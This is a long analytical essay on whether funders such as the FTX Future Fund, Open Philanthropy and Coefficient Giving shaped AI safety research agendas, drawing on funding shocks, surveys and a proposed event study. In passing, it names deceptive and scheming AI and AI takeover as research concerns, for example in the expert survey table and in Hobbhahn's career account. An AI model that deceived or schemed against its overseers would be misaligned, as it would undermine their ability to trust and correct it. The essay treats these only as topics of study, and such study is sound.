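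The FTX Future Fund made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million in its first four months, according to its progress report (2022). Of these, 76 were for AI and totaled $20 million, more than the $16.6 million Open Philanthropy awarded through its 2021 call. One of the largest AI grants was $5 million for Ought, which was building a research assistant on top of a language model. Another $1.5 million supported work on alignment theory in Cornell's mathematics department, and more than 20 students got between $3,000 and $20,000 each for summer projects, mostly in AI safety. The fund also put $34 million into effective altruism, so it was funding the shared culture as well as the research.

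The Future Fund's own staff chose few of its AI projects. The fund had given more than 100 outsiders their own budgets, and they made 60 of the 76 AI grants. Staff checked their choices mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, usually within three days. A researcher who wanted to please the fund would have had to guess the tastes of a hundred people. The fund's collapse is therefore a better test of whether researchers could carry on without the money than of whether a single funder steered their work.

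If shared culture or common evidence had led the grantees to their topics, we would expect them to have looked for other money to do the same work. We would expect many to have left research if the fund had mattered mainly through selection. Both seem to have happened. The American Bankruptcy Institute reports that at least 20 researchers at leading universities had grants of more than $100,000. PYMNTS (2023), summarising a Reuters report, describes academics who never received promised money, others who were trying to pay theirs back, and a student who had to drop out of a PhD.

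Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply for emergency support and judged applications by its usual standard, according to Longterm Wiki. Open Philanthropy records $753,162 for individuals' career plans, in addition to its grants to organisations. This complicates the experiment, because the loss of one funder increased the influence of another. A former Future Fund grantee who moved to a topic Open Philanthropy liked may still have been influenced by Open Philanthropy, even if the Future Fund no longer had any influence.

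ChatGPT appeared 19 days after the bankruptcy. In a November 2024 appeal to donors, Lightcone Infrastructure reported that many measures of activity on LessWrong peaked in 2023, the year after the field lost one of its largest funders. It attributed the peak to ChatGPT and two widely read pieces by Yudkowsky. It also thought that the scandal had reduced interest in almost everything connected with effective altruism, and that 80,000 Hours and the Effective Altruism Forum had suffered more than LessWrong.

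Money, evidence and culture therefore all changed within a few months. Suppose 100 people worked on some topic before the collapse and 130 a year later. The lost grants may have removed 10 people and the scandal another 10, while ChatGPT brought in 50. The total would be the same if the lost grants removed nobody, the scandal removed 5 and ChatGPT brought in 35.

A comparison among the fund's own grantees would be fairer. Some had received all their money by November 2022 and others were still waiting for it, but both groups saw the release of ChatGPT and lived through the scandal. Even this comparison is flawed, because grantees who had received all their money could still lose some of it. Lightcone returned about half of its Future Fund money in a settlement with FTX's bankruptcy estate and spent another 15 per cent of the original sum on lawyers. Its head, Oliver Habryka, reports that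 the dispute took most of his energy for a year. Some grantees may have produced less research because they were handling legal disputes.

### Good Ventures leaves some areas

The second loss is easier to interpret. In June 2024 Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, announced that it would leave a handful of areas that made up less than 5 per cent of its yearly giving, including most efforts to build up the rationalist community. It attributed the decision to its own overstretched leaders, not to Open Philanthropy's staff, and denied that it was judging the value of the work. Good Ventures also declined to fund research on "digital minds", which asks whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally.

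Moskovitz explained himself at length in comments, now displayed as anonymous, under Open Philanthropy's announcement. He said each unusual grant used up his attention and political influence as well as his money, and caused him stress, so he wanted to accept those burdens only where he felt real conviction. He also disliked the rationalist habit of discussing ideas without regard to their social consequences. He wrote that he couldn't choose the community's norms, "but I can control whether I fuel it". He acknowledged that many people at Open Philanthropy disagreed with him.

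That disagreement makes the event useful for separating the effect of funding from that of culture. The evaluators held much the same opinion of the work as before, and researchers had the same evidence about AI, but the donor would no longer pay. The culture did change somewhat, though. Habryka told Moskovitz that people had become more cautious about associating with the defunded groups, which Moskovitz accepted and regretted. The two losses were also connected. Moskovitz recalled that FTX's arrival had made him feel other large donors were coming, and that after it collapsed he had worried about being almost the only one again.

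### Lightcone under other donors

Lightcone, the best-documented case, had depended mainly on the Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and SFF. Open Philanthropy had begun to withdraw before the 2024 announcement. Open Philanthropy (2023) recommended $2.96 million for Lightcone over two years, including a $370,000 "exit grant" for its work outside LessWrong and new projects. Lightcone's spending fell from about $8 million a year to about $3 million.

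Individual donors made up part of the difference. Two cryptocurrency entrepreneurs, Jed McCaleb and Ethereum co-creator Vitalik Buterin, each gave $1 million in 2023. A public appeal that closed in January 2025 raised more than $2.1 million of its $3 million goal. Lightcone's Berkeley venue, Lighthaven, earned $1.8 million in 2024, compared with the $1 million Lightcone had expected. SFF continued to help, but about half of its recommenders usually had to recuse themselves because they were friends with Lightcone's staff, which reduced Lightcone's grants.

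Lightcone kept its main priorities. It continued to run LessWrong and Lighthaven, and Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025) still allocates most of the requested money to LessWrong and related projects. It also took on more work aimed at the general public, including websites for the forecast *AI 2027* and for a book by Yudkowsky and Soares that argues superhuman AI would kill everyone. Lightcone may have felt freer to publish this work because it no longer had to consider a cautious donor's reputation. But rapid progress in AI could have made public warnings seem more urgent anyway.

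This persistence fits the shared-culture explanation, but the replacement donors came largely from the same circles. Habryka argued in his exchange with Moskovitz that the community's stranger ideas were what first attracted Buterin, McCaleb and Tallinn. The culture may therefore have supplied both the priorities and the people willing to fund them. We would need a period when Lightcone depended on outsiders to learn whether it would have kept its priorities under a funder with different tastes. Moskovitz resumed funding Lightcone in 2026, giving it $3 million through SFF's evaluators.

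Habryka stopped working on Lightspeed Grants, a Lightcone project, largely because Open Philanthropy had ended its support for all of Lightcone's work except LessWrong. The project was meant to let several donors share the same evaluators, and he hoped it would make the field less dependent on Open Philanthropy. He also recalls that Open Philanthropy's staff had discouraged him from such work for years. In July 2026 he announced Lightcone Commons, which is based on much the same idea, with Tallinn and Moskovitz among its first funders. So the loss of money changed what Lightcone worked on for some time, but not what Habryka wanted to do. Anyone who looked only at Lightcone's projects would have wrongly concluded that his priorities had changed.

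Lightcone's survival is also weak evidence about particular research agendas. Most people who write on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum don't work for Lightcone, so its loss of income didn't directly affect their salaries. It would be better to compare the share of Alignment Forum posts on each topic before and after June 2024, separately for writers who lost a grant and those who didn't.

Research on digital minds would make a more direct test, because Good Ventures reversed its decision in October 2025 and became willing to consider grants on the subject again. If researchers had depended on this one donor, their output should have grown more slowly after June 2024 and faster after October 2025, allowing for the months it takes to finish a paper. If they were mainly responding to culture or evidence, neither date should matter much. The test would have low statistical power, since few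 people study the subject and other funders, including Longview and Macroscopic, were interested in it. Models were also becoming more lifelike, which could have increased interest in the subject regardless of who funded it.

For different reasons, METR and the Center for AI Safety had no recent money from Open Philanthropy, the main funder, around the start of 2025. METR kept testing frontier models, work that Open Philanthropy also considered important. The Center for AI Safety received $1.1 million from SFF's 2024 round, and its political arm received another $1.6 million. The Center's director, Hendrycks, is the critic who blamed grantmakers for the popularity of mechanistic interpretability. A second funder can evidently keep a dissenting group going, but SFF's budget was too small to support many groups of that size.

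### The groups that nobody can survey

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington lobbying group, did not find enough replacement money. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, who also compiled the census of grantmakers' backgrounds, warned in 2025 that the group would have to close unless it raised more within 30 days. It had started with four volunteers in June 2023 and reached ten staff in January 2025. It wanted Congress to require independent safety audits of the most advanced AI systems and to create an office that could block a system's release.

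The Center for AI Policy revised its proposal in April 2025 to attract Republicans, giving private auditors a larger role and government officials a smaller one. It left more moderate bills, such as funding for voluntary standards, mainly to other organisations. It also did not become a research group, although Green-Lowe believed that funders preferred research. The staff were still finishing an estimate of what their proposed law would cost in what the Center's *AI Policy Weekly #77* describes as its last normal week.

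Green-Lowe had been a rationalist and an effective altruist for 15 years, but that was not enough to get his agenda funded. This is hard to explain by shared culture alone, and the closure of his organisation looks more like the result of funders selecting among agendas. But funders may have doubted the organisation rather than its approach. Much of the original team left soon after the first professional hires, and Green-Lowe, who had never formally led an organisation before, was for a time also its legislative director and fundraiser.

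Organisations that survive a loss of funding are a biased sample. Anyone who interviewed organisations in 2026 would find Lightcone and METR but not the Center for AI Policy. In a hypothetical case, 40 groups lose their main funder, and half of them work on topics that the remaining donors like. Of these 20, 16 find new money, compared with 4 of the other 20, and no group changes its agenda. The favoured topics' share of the groups rises from 50 to 80 per cent. But an investigator who interviews the 20 survivors will find that all of them kept their priorities, and may conclude that funding has no effect.

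If groups that adopt the remaining donors' priorities are more likely to survive, a survey of survivors will instead exaggerate how many groups changed course. In both cases, the investigator should start from a list of everyone who had funding before the loss and count closures as results. The list should include individuals, because a student who leaves a PhD is even easier to overlook than an organisation that closes.

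### The expansion since 2024

The recent gain is far larger than either loss. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Coefficient gives two reasons for the increase. Rapid progress in AI has persuaded its staff that very powerful systems may arrive within a few years, and they want organisations to be ready to use money from an expected wave of new donors. The rapid progress affects researchers too. If more people take up AI control between 2024 and 2026, the grants may have drawn them in, or they may have been worried by the same models that worried Coefficient. Anyone who only compared the two years would attribute both effects to the grants.

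The field's growth also began too early for the money to explain all of it. Silva and Oduro's count of safety papers grew eightfold between 2023 and 2025, and many of the later papers must have been under way before Coefficient's budget doubled. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving's staff acknowledged that they had been slow to act on the view that better models made technical safety research more worthwhile, and said they were glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had paid for some of this research in the meantime.

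Coefficient describes staff time as the main limit on its giving, so money probably reached some topics late because nobody had time to evaluate the grants. An investigator could use this delay. The date a new grantmaker started on a topic is less closely tied to the topic's promise than the date of a large grant. If research grew soon after new grantmakers started, but not before, that would be better evidence of funder influence than a rise in total spending. Coefficient may still have hired first for the topics it found most promising, so the investigator would have to check whether research was already growing before each hire.

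Many of the biggest awards expand work that Coefficient already funded. Redwood Research is to get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, is to get $68 million over three years, more than double what it received in the previous four. Coefficient has also encouraged its strongest grantees to propose larger budgets. These grantees will hire and train people, as the favoured researchers did in Holman and Bruner's simulations, so the field can become more concentrated on their topics even if no one changes topic.

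Some of the new money could have the opposite effect. Besides the grant to Resolution, Coefficient gave $10 million towards an institute where the Fields Medalist Jacob Tsimerman will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation. These mathematicians have different training and colleagues from current safety researchers, so they might bring new problems into the field. But they might also learn what counts as a good problem from the safety researchers they meet.

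### Who will advise the new donors

New donors would test the influence of funders better than a richer Coefficient would, provided that they don't all ask the same people for advice. The largest group may be Anthropic's shareholders. The company's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Those pledges were worth about $38 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation, and investors valued the company at several times that valuation when it went public in November. The pledges are not legally binding, and nobody knows how much of the money will go to AI safety.

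The table combines details from Manifund and Coefficient with the personal ties described earlier.

| Source of money | Who decides or advises | Ties to existing funders and the community |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's co-founders | Each founder can choose | Dario Amodei and Chris Olah advised Open Philanthropy; Daniela Amodei is married to Karnofsky |
| OpenAI Foundation | Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the AI programme | It hired the director of Schmidt Sciences' safety programme |
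| More than 20 donors advised by Coefficient | Coefficient's partnerships team | The same organisation advises Good Ventures |
| Lightcone Commons, about $45 million in its first round | Fifteen evaluators, including Yudkowsky, Soares and Habryka | Several are leading figures in the rationalist community |
| GTR AI Safety Fund, €50 million over three to seven years | Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, and his sister Lisa | Earlier grants went to established safety groups such as Apollo Research |

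Few of these donors are clearly independent of the existing network. If Dario Amodei and Olah now pay for the kind of research they set out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, their choices will not be an independent judgement of Open Philanthropy's early priorities. Donors whose wealth is in Anthropic shares also have a financial reason to prefer technical research over campaigns to halt AI development. The OpenAI Foundation may differ more, since its AI programme also covers biological and cyber defences and the effects of AI on young people.

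New money may not attract new people quickly either. The Future Fund hoped its 2022 open call would bring in technology founders from outside the field. It received more than 1,700 applications, but most of the ones it found interesting came from people already working on its priorities or from effective altruists. Donors with unusual tastes can still fund only the researchers who apply. In the first year or two, the new donors' grants could therefore resemble Coefficient's even if their advisers preferred other work.

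If agendas stayed similar after several years under donors with unrelated advisers, funder influence would be a less likely explanation. The similarity could instead come from shared evidence or from a culture among researchers that no longer depended on one funder. We would learn very little from the same result under donors who shared advisers, because neither the advice nor the culture would have changed.

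Greater variety would be ambiguous too, since a larger budget produces some variety by itself. Suppose a funder ranks 100 proposals and can afford only the top 20, of which 16 are on its favourite topics. If its budget grows enough to fund all 100, of which 50 are on those topics, their share falls from 80 to 50 per cent, although the funder's preferences haven't changed. To separate the effect of new donors from that of more money, an investigator should compare the new donors' grants with the additional grants that Coefficient makes as its own budget grows.

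### An event study to register now

An event study tracks an outcome over several periods before and after an event. Most of the money from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's shareholders is still to come, so an investigator could register the design of such a study in December 2026, before seeing which topics get funded.

The investigator would first fix a list of about 100 narrow topics. The main outcome would be the number of researchers who produce work on each topic each quarter, including preprints, forum posts, company reports and conference papers. People who don't know who funded the work would classify it by its methods and experiments, not by its label.

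A topic would count as funded if the new donors together announced at least $2 million for it during 2027. The investigator would match each funded topic with comparison topics that got no such money but had grown at a similar rate in 2024 and 2025, the baseline years. Each comparison topic would have the same event date as its funded topic. The investigator would follow all the topics until the end of 2029 and would report 2026 separately, because researchers and Coefficient were already preparing for the new donors that year.

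The expected number of researchers on a topic in a given quarter would be

exp(*topic* + *quarter* + *b*ₖ × Funded)

The first two terms allow for each topic's usual size and for changes that affect the whole field, such as a new model. Funded is 1 for funded topics and 0 for the others. Each *k*, the number of quarters since the first large grant (negative for earlier quarters), has its own *b*. The *b* for one baseline quarter is set to zero, and the others are measured relative to it. If *b* is 0.2 two years after the grant, the topic has about 22 per cent more researchers than expected from its comparison topics. If *b* was already rising before the grant, the donors were probably following the researchers.

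With 100 topics the study could detect only fairly large effects. If 40 topics got money, and growth varied between similar topics by about 0.4 on this logarithmic scale, the smallest reliably detectable *b* would be

2.8 × 0.4 × √(1/40 + 1/60) = 0.23

This is an increase of about 26 per cent. Splitting the field into narrower topics would give more comparisons, but people would move between them so easily that a gain for one topic would often be a loss for a related one.

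The registration should also name everyone active in the field in 2025. The investigator can then follow both those who stay and those who leave, and tell whether funding changed what researchers worked on (steering) or which researchers stayed in the field (selection).

Finally, the investigator should record each new donor's advisers before the grants appear, and whether those advisers had worked for an existing funder or belonged to the community. If donors with such advisers choose much the same topics as Coefficient and donors with outside advisers do not, the advisers' shared culture is a likely reason for the agreement among funders. If donors with outside advisers choose those topics too, common evidence becomes more plausible, especially if these donors also turn down many applications on the topics Coefficient avoids.

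## What researchers and grantmakers say about why they chose their priorities

Asking people directly why they chose their priorities can reveal things that no grant database records, such as a conversation at a workshop or a plan they dropped before applying. Since 2020, AI safety researchers have described their choices in surveys, interviews and personal accounts, while applicants and grantmakers have argued publicly about how funders decide. But the main funder ran the largest surveys and mostly asked people it already knew.

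### Where people learn the shared outlook

In 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues published a study of AI safety's "epistemic culture", meaning its shared values and its ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. According to a summary by CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, they examined career advice and web forums, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that building the community and producing its research reinforce each other.

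A student might join a campus society, read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, find the forums and take a job building language models. Philanthropists have paid for many of these activities, but the student would have no reason to mention a funder when asked about career choices.

| Activity | Example | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Forums | LessWrong | Open Philanthropy, the Future Fund, SFF and individual donors |
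| Career advice | 80,000 Hours | Open Philanthropy, among others |
| Forecasting | Forecasts of AI progress | Various; Open Philanthropy had a forecasting programme |
| Research | Safety papers | Philanthropists, companies, universities and governments |
| Prizes | 2023 AI Worldviews Contest | Open Philanthropy |

Open Philanthropy itself ran the contest in the last row, and one of the prizes was $75,000. Ahmed and colleagues also noted that the Future Fund's grants had strengthened and enlarged the community.

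The study explains how a belief could spread from a forum to a company or a government office. It is less useful for measuring the funders' part, because Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine parallel communities, such as AI ethics, in depth. Comparing a community that had similar forums but different donors would have told us more about the funders' effect. They also published in a journal issue with a critical purpose. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes the issue's argument that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seem to limit what computer scientists can say in print.

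### What drew people into the field

Open Philanthropy ran its first large survey from September to November 2020. It invited 242 people and offered them $200 each, and 217 completed the questionnaire, which took about three hours. Most of them worked on, or were interested in, "longtermist" causes, which aim to improve the distant future and include AI safety.

Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* reports that, among 34 influences listed in a questionnaire, respondents gave organisations 60 to 70 per cent of the credit for their impact, books and other writings 20 to 30 per cent, and local groups and discussion platforms 10 to 20 per cent. A different question, about each person's few largest influences, also counted individuals they had talked to, who got roughly 30 per cent of the credit, compared with 40 per cent for organisations and 15 per cent for writings.

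The survey can't explain why people agree with Open Philanthropy, because agreement helped determine who was invited. Staff and advisers picked people whose careers they expected to be especially valuable. In practice, they defined "longtermist priority work" as work that Open Philanthropy's longtermist staff considered a high priority. Someone who had left for a subject the funder thought unimportant would probably not have been invited. Rose acknowledges that the answers are mainly success stories.

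In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal (2026) reports on a second survey, from 2023, in which respondents were asked to name the four most important influences on their careers without being given a list. Bergal works on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, which pays for training and recruitment. Of the 329 respondents, 60 per cent named at least one programme or organisation that her team was funding.

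| Influence | Share who named it | Connection with Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 25% | It funded many of them |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% | Grantee |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% | Grantee |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 11% | Much of it is older than the funder's AI grants |
| Lightcone, including LessWrong | 5% | Grantee |
| Open Philanthropy | 4% | The funder itself |
| MATS | 2% | Grantee |

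Only 4 per cent named Open Philanthropy, though 60 per cent named something it paid for. If an interviewer had asked these people whether a funder had influenced them, many whose careers had depended on Open Philanthropy's money would probably have said no. But the 60 per cent does not measure the funder's effect, since some of the student groups and conferences would have existed without it. Bergal also warns that her team found respondents partly through organisations Open Philanthropy funded, and that knowing who was running the survey may have made respondents think of those organisations.

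The question was also about careers, not research agendas. A university group may persuade a student to work on AI safety without making interpretability more attractive than evaluations. Respondents mentioned programmes that teach particular research methods much less often; six named MATS, and seven named one of Redwood Research's technical bootcamps. The survey is therefore decent evidence that Open Philanthropy helped enlarge the field, but it provides little evidence about which topics the new people chose.

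### Three careers

Bergal also asked some successful people how they got into the field. She says she chose them partly to illustrate her argument, and she used the AI model Claude to summarise most of their stories. Still, some of these accounts cover how people chose their topics, which the survey does not.

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, found the community at 14 through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. He later joined Cambridge's effective altruism group, and a call with 80,000 Hours made an AI safety career seem more realistic. The community drew him to AI safety, but he came to interpretability through a job at Anthropic, where Chris Olah mentored him and he discovered that he was well suited to the work.

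Marius Hobbhahn received *Superintelligence* in his first week at university, in 2015. In 2022 he began doing safety research on the side with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which he says left him with "no excuse anymore". He then joined MATS, where he concluded that deceptive AI was the biggest problem and that nobody was building tests for it. He founded Apollo Research to build those tests, and says it would not exist without MATS.

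Hobbhahn's mentor at MATS was Evan Hubinger, who also regards deception as the main danger to test for. Hobbhahn may have learned this view from Hubinger or chosen him as a mentor because they already agreed. Even Hobbhahn may not know how much each mattered. If he learned it from Hubinger, Coefficient's funding of MATS affected his agenda, although nobody at Coefficient had to tell him what to study.

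Max Nadeau, who helps choose Coefficient's technical grants, worked at Redwood before joining the funder. As a student he went to a small workshop, where he was offered a job teaching at Redwood's bootcamp, and this turned into an internship. At Redwood he got to know Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient), who hired him when he graduated. Redwood is run by researchers and was already a grantee, so the funder was supporting an organisation that helped train one of its own evaluators. If Nadeau now favours research like Redwood's, the reason could be shared culture, the funder's influence on him, or Redwood's influence on the funder.

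### Preferences stated outside a grant application

Researchers may speak more frankly about their priorities when no grant depends on the answer. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked for their own views instead of deference to others. When asked which research would reduce the danger most, six favoured mechanistic interpretability and two spoke against it. Four favoured "black box" evaluations, which test a model's behaviour without looking inside it, and four favoured work that would help governments.

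McLean had expected more agreement. The interviewees also disagreed about whether human-level AI would resemble current language models and whether an AI takeover was the main danger. These answers suggest that researchers in the same community, who often share a funder, can still disagree on basic questions.

Several interviewees offered explanations for the convergence that does exist. Eight thought the field was too insular, and four thought people adopted the views of a few leaders too readily. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, said that one way the movement seeks power is by favouring people worried about AI risk for jobs and grants, which would mean the field selects for people who share that worry. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, suspected that technical people had convinced themselves that the work they enjoyed was the most important. That could lead researchers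 and grantmakers who used to be researchers to agree without either group influencing the other.

Hubinger's explanation was based on shared evidence. Some interviewees criticised MIRI's theoretical research, and he replied that theory had been the best option when there were no capable general-purpose models to experiment on. He now considers experiments the best option. Berger gave much the same reason for Coefficient's turn towards experiments, though their agreement is not independent evidence if they had discussed it.

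McLean's counts are minimums, since not every subject came up in every interview. He works for FAR.AI, which Coefficient funds, and nobody from MIRI was available for an interview. Many interviewees spoke under their own names, so they had some reason to be tactful about funders.

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) collected anonymous answers from 53 researchers. Most of the invitations went out in December 2024, before Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals, so the call can't have suggested the answers of those who replied promptly. Respondents chose the fields they knew and rated narrower areas within them from 1 to 5, both on how much solving the area's problems would reduce severe harm and on how much progress $10 million could bring in two years. Multiplying the two average ratings gave a score for each area.

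| Area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| How new abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming and related abilities | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
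| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Like Open Philanthropy, the respondents preferred practical tests and monitoring to theory. They weren't pitching a proposal, so applicants telling a funder what it wants to hear can't explain this agreement. The published results don't separate respondents by funder, so the agreement could still come from shared culture, common evidence or earlier funding.

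The exact ranking means little. If one of the three people who rated the top area's importance had given it 3 instead of 5, its score would have fallen to 18.4, below all the others in the table. Only about one in ten of the 515 people invited took part, and most invitations went to people whose papers the organisers had used to illustrate each area. The two-year limit also put theory at a disadvantage. Specialists rated some work on understanding models' internal reasoning as important but not achievable with $10 million. They may have sincerely doubted that it could be done for that amount, or they may have wanted a larger budget.

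### Who made interpretability popular?

Hendrycks claims that Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers" caused the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability. Nanda says he took up the subject at Anthropic under Olah, which supports the part about Anthropic. Olah also supplied the ideas for the interpretability section of Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for proposals, which supports the part about grantmakers.

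By the time of McLean's interviews, though, Cotra, who then handled technical grants at Open Philanthropy, the main funder, was less enthusiastic about mechanistic interpretability. She told him that black-box evaluations deserved more work relative to interpretability than they were getting. She thought researchers had "no traction" on interpretability and perhaps too little time for a breakthrough. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, a major grantee, agreed. If students were still rushing into interpretability, they were not simply following Cotra's preferences.

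*A genealogy of AI safety*, a LessWrong post, estimates that interpretability gets about 37 times the scientific attention that its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. That grant total looks far too low, because a single Open Philanthropy grant would account for most of it, before counting the awards from the 2021 call. If the total were accurate, the gap would be strong evidence against grantmakers as the cause. The total also excludes salaries at Anthropic and DeepMind, so the comparison can't test Hendrycks's claim about Anthropic.

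Hendrycks has a conflict of interest, because his Center for AI Safety competes with interpretability groups for money and staff. But he also knows the funders and the field well. The people best able to observe a funder's influence often have something to gain or lose by describing it.

Saphra and Wiegreffe's joke that funders need recipients is about academics adopting a label. Transformer reports a related complaint from researchers in natural language processing, the older field that studies how computers handle language. They say that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability often rediscover already published methods. If they are right, some of the surge in mechanistic interpretability is old research under a new name, and agendas have converged less than their titles suggest.

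The clearest account of steering in Transformer's article is about a company, OpenAI. A former employee, who asked not to be named for fear of retaliation, said that lawyers, policy staff and communications staff checked research before publication, and that most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look, not whether it was right. The employee said this affected which projects people were willing to start, since nobody wants to spend months on a paper that may never be published. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembered being fairly well insulated from commercial pressure but suspected that staying insulated had become harder.

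Someone who has left a company and speaks anonymously can say such things with little risk. A philanthropic grantee usually can't get away from a funder by changing jobs, because the next employer may depend on the same funder.

### Complaints from applicants and replies from funders

Rejected applicants have less to lose by criticizing funders. Green-Lowe, whose Center for AI Policy closed for lack of money, complained in 2025 that he had never known what the funders expected, and he published their rejection letters to support his complaint.

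Open Philanthropy wrote to Green-Lowe that his group did not meet its "especially high bar" for organisations that lobby, and that it doubted the group's political skills. The letter gave no scores and did not indicate how much better the group would have had to be. Longview wrote that it had found more promising opportunities than its donors could fund. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund said he didn't think any functioning fund used formal criteria. Green-Lowe, who had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services, replied that many foundations publish scoring sheets and explain them to applicants in advance.

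His complaint is a little too broad, because Open Philanthropy had published a list of considerations for AI governance grants, including an applicant's track record, strategic judgment and cost-effectiveness. But it did not say how it would weigh or measure them.

Vague criteria should also make it harder for a funder to steer applicants, though it can still select those whose work it likes. Green-Lowe wrote that if he had known the donors' expectations in 2023, he might have turned down the job or changed the group's work to meet them. On this reading, his experience is evidence for selection and against deliberate steering, at least in AI policy. Technical researchers had clearer guidance, since Open Philanthropy named the topics it wanted in its calls for proposals.

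In one of the comments he received from SFF, a recommender admitted to not being a Washington insider and to relying mainly on what people in Washington said. SFF's recommenders may therefore agree with each other, or with another funder, because they consulted the same few people. If so, counting them as separate judges would overstate how much independent support a project had.

People also complained that Open Philanthropy funded too little technical research. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one writer guessed that it had about one full-time grantmaker for the subject. Another commenter thought it was wrong to encourage hundreds of young people to train for careers in AI safety when there was so little money for them afterwards. Peter Favaloro, who was building a new technical grants team at Open Philanthropy, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its giving.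 He added that when his colleagues looked for opportunities they had missed, they found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start.

In his first point, Favaloro admits that the funder had limited its own influence. His second point is harder to assess because his team decided what counted as excellent. For example, a funder that prefers experiments will find few excellent projects in a field of theorists, however good the theorists are.

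A later post by his colleagues, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, shows how much each evaluator's judgment can matter. It says a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. The job includes finding people to found new projects, which goes well beyond choosing among researchers' proposals. The post is a recruitment notice, so its writers had reason to make the job sound important, but they had no obvious reason to invent the duty of finding founders.

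In its 2025 appeal for more donors, Coefficient Giving acknowledged that the field's philanthropic money came largely from it and Good Ventures, and that other donors could correct their blind spots. It said Good Ventures might, for example, pass over conservative groups that could do useful work on AI policy. It also said that many of its best grantees wanted most of their money to come from elsewhere, so each dollar from another donor could let them accept about one more from Good Ventures.

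This admission is more credible than a denial would be because it is mildly embarrassing. But it also served a purpose, since the article invited donors to take Coefficient's advice.

### Why sincere answers can be wrong

In a forum post, *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy says he has believed since 2010 that superintelligence built under anything like current conditions would probably kill or disempower everyone. Open Philanthropy began to fund AI safety research five years after that, so his employer can't have given him the belief. He also thinks social pressure has little to do with why he sounds less certain than Yudkowsky. He can date the belief fairly reliably, but his judgment about social pressure is much less certain, because it is hard for anyone to know how they would have talked among different friends.

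Researchers can remember what interested them in a topic, but they seldom know what would have interested them without a particular course, mentor or grant. One of McLean's interviewees suspected that many people defer to others without realising it. McLean asked interviewees for their own opinions, but people who defer in this way would give opinions they sincerely hold and may have taken from others.

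Suppose a funder has changed the topics of 30 out of 100 grantees. Twenty of them came to like the new topic during a course the funder paid for, and now regard it as their own choice. The other ten know they switched for the money, but six keep quiet because they will need another grant. Only the remaining four would report the funder's influence in a survey, so it would miss 26 of the 30 cases.

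Suppose the same funder has rejected 100 people, ten because of their topic and the rest because their proposals were weak. If 25 of them say they were rejected for their topic, the survey will count two and a half times as many such rejections as there were. The funder changed the work of three times as many people as it rejected for their topics, but an investigator who believed every answer would conclude that it chose people for their views and almost never changed anyone's mind.

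Anonymity would help only with the six who kept quiet. The 20 who don't know they were influenced still couldn't report it, and the rejected applicants might be less careful in their complaints if they were anonymous.

### Asking about unrestricted money

A better survey would ask researchers about their plans instead of their motives. They would first report how they divide their time among topics now. They would then say how they would divide it if a donor with no opinion about AI gave them five years of salary, staff and computing, with no reports to write and no possibility of renewal.

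The survey should go to people with a grant from the main funder, people it rejected, and people who never applied. Suppose the average share of time on the funder's favoured topics came out like this:

| Group | Now | With unrestricted money |
|---|---|---|
| Funded | 70% | 50% |
| Rejected | 40% | 40% |
| Never applied | 45% | 45% |

Funded researchers would be spending 20 percentage points more on these topics than they wanted to, which points to steering. They would still want to spend 10 points more than the rejected group, and that difference could come from selection or from tastes they acquired after getting a grant. If the funded group had answered 70 per cent to both questions, their answers would show no sign of conscious steering. If all three groups had wanted to spend about 65 per cent, shared culture or common evidence would be the more likely explanation.

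People whom the funder had discouraged from applying would show a large gap between the work they do and the work they would prefer to do. An employer's demands could also cause this gap, so the survey should include a question about which jobs and grants the person had considered.

The investigator could strengthen the test by varying the imaginary donor at random. Half the respondents would read that the money came from the neutral donor, and the other half that it came from Coefficient, which might renew the grant. Random assignment would make the two groups similar, so a difference in their plans would show how far people adjust to what they think Coefficient wants. With 300 people in each group, and about half of them putting a favoured topic first, the study could reliably detect a difference of about 11 percentage points.

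Six hundred answers would be hard to get at the response rate O'Brien and colleagues achieved, since it would take about 6,000 invitations. Open Philanthropy got nearly nine in ten people to answer its 2020 survey, but it paid them and many already knew its staff. Paying 600 people $200 each would cost $120,000, which is small compared with the grants in question. Only the funders have a full list of rejected applicants, so they would have to send those invitations. An independent university team should hold the answers and report no group so small that a funder could recognise its members. In agent foundations, a topic and a city might identify someone.

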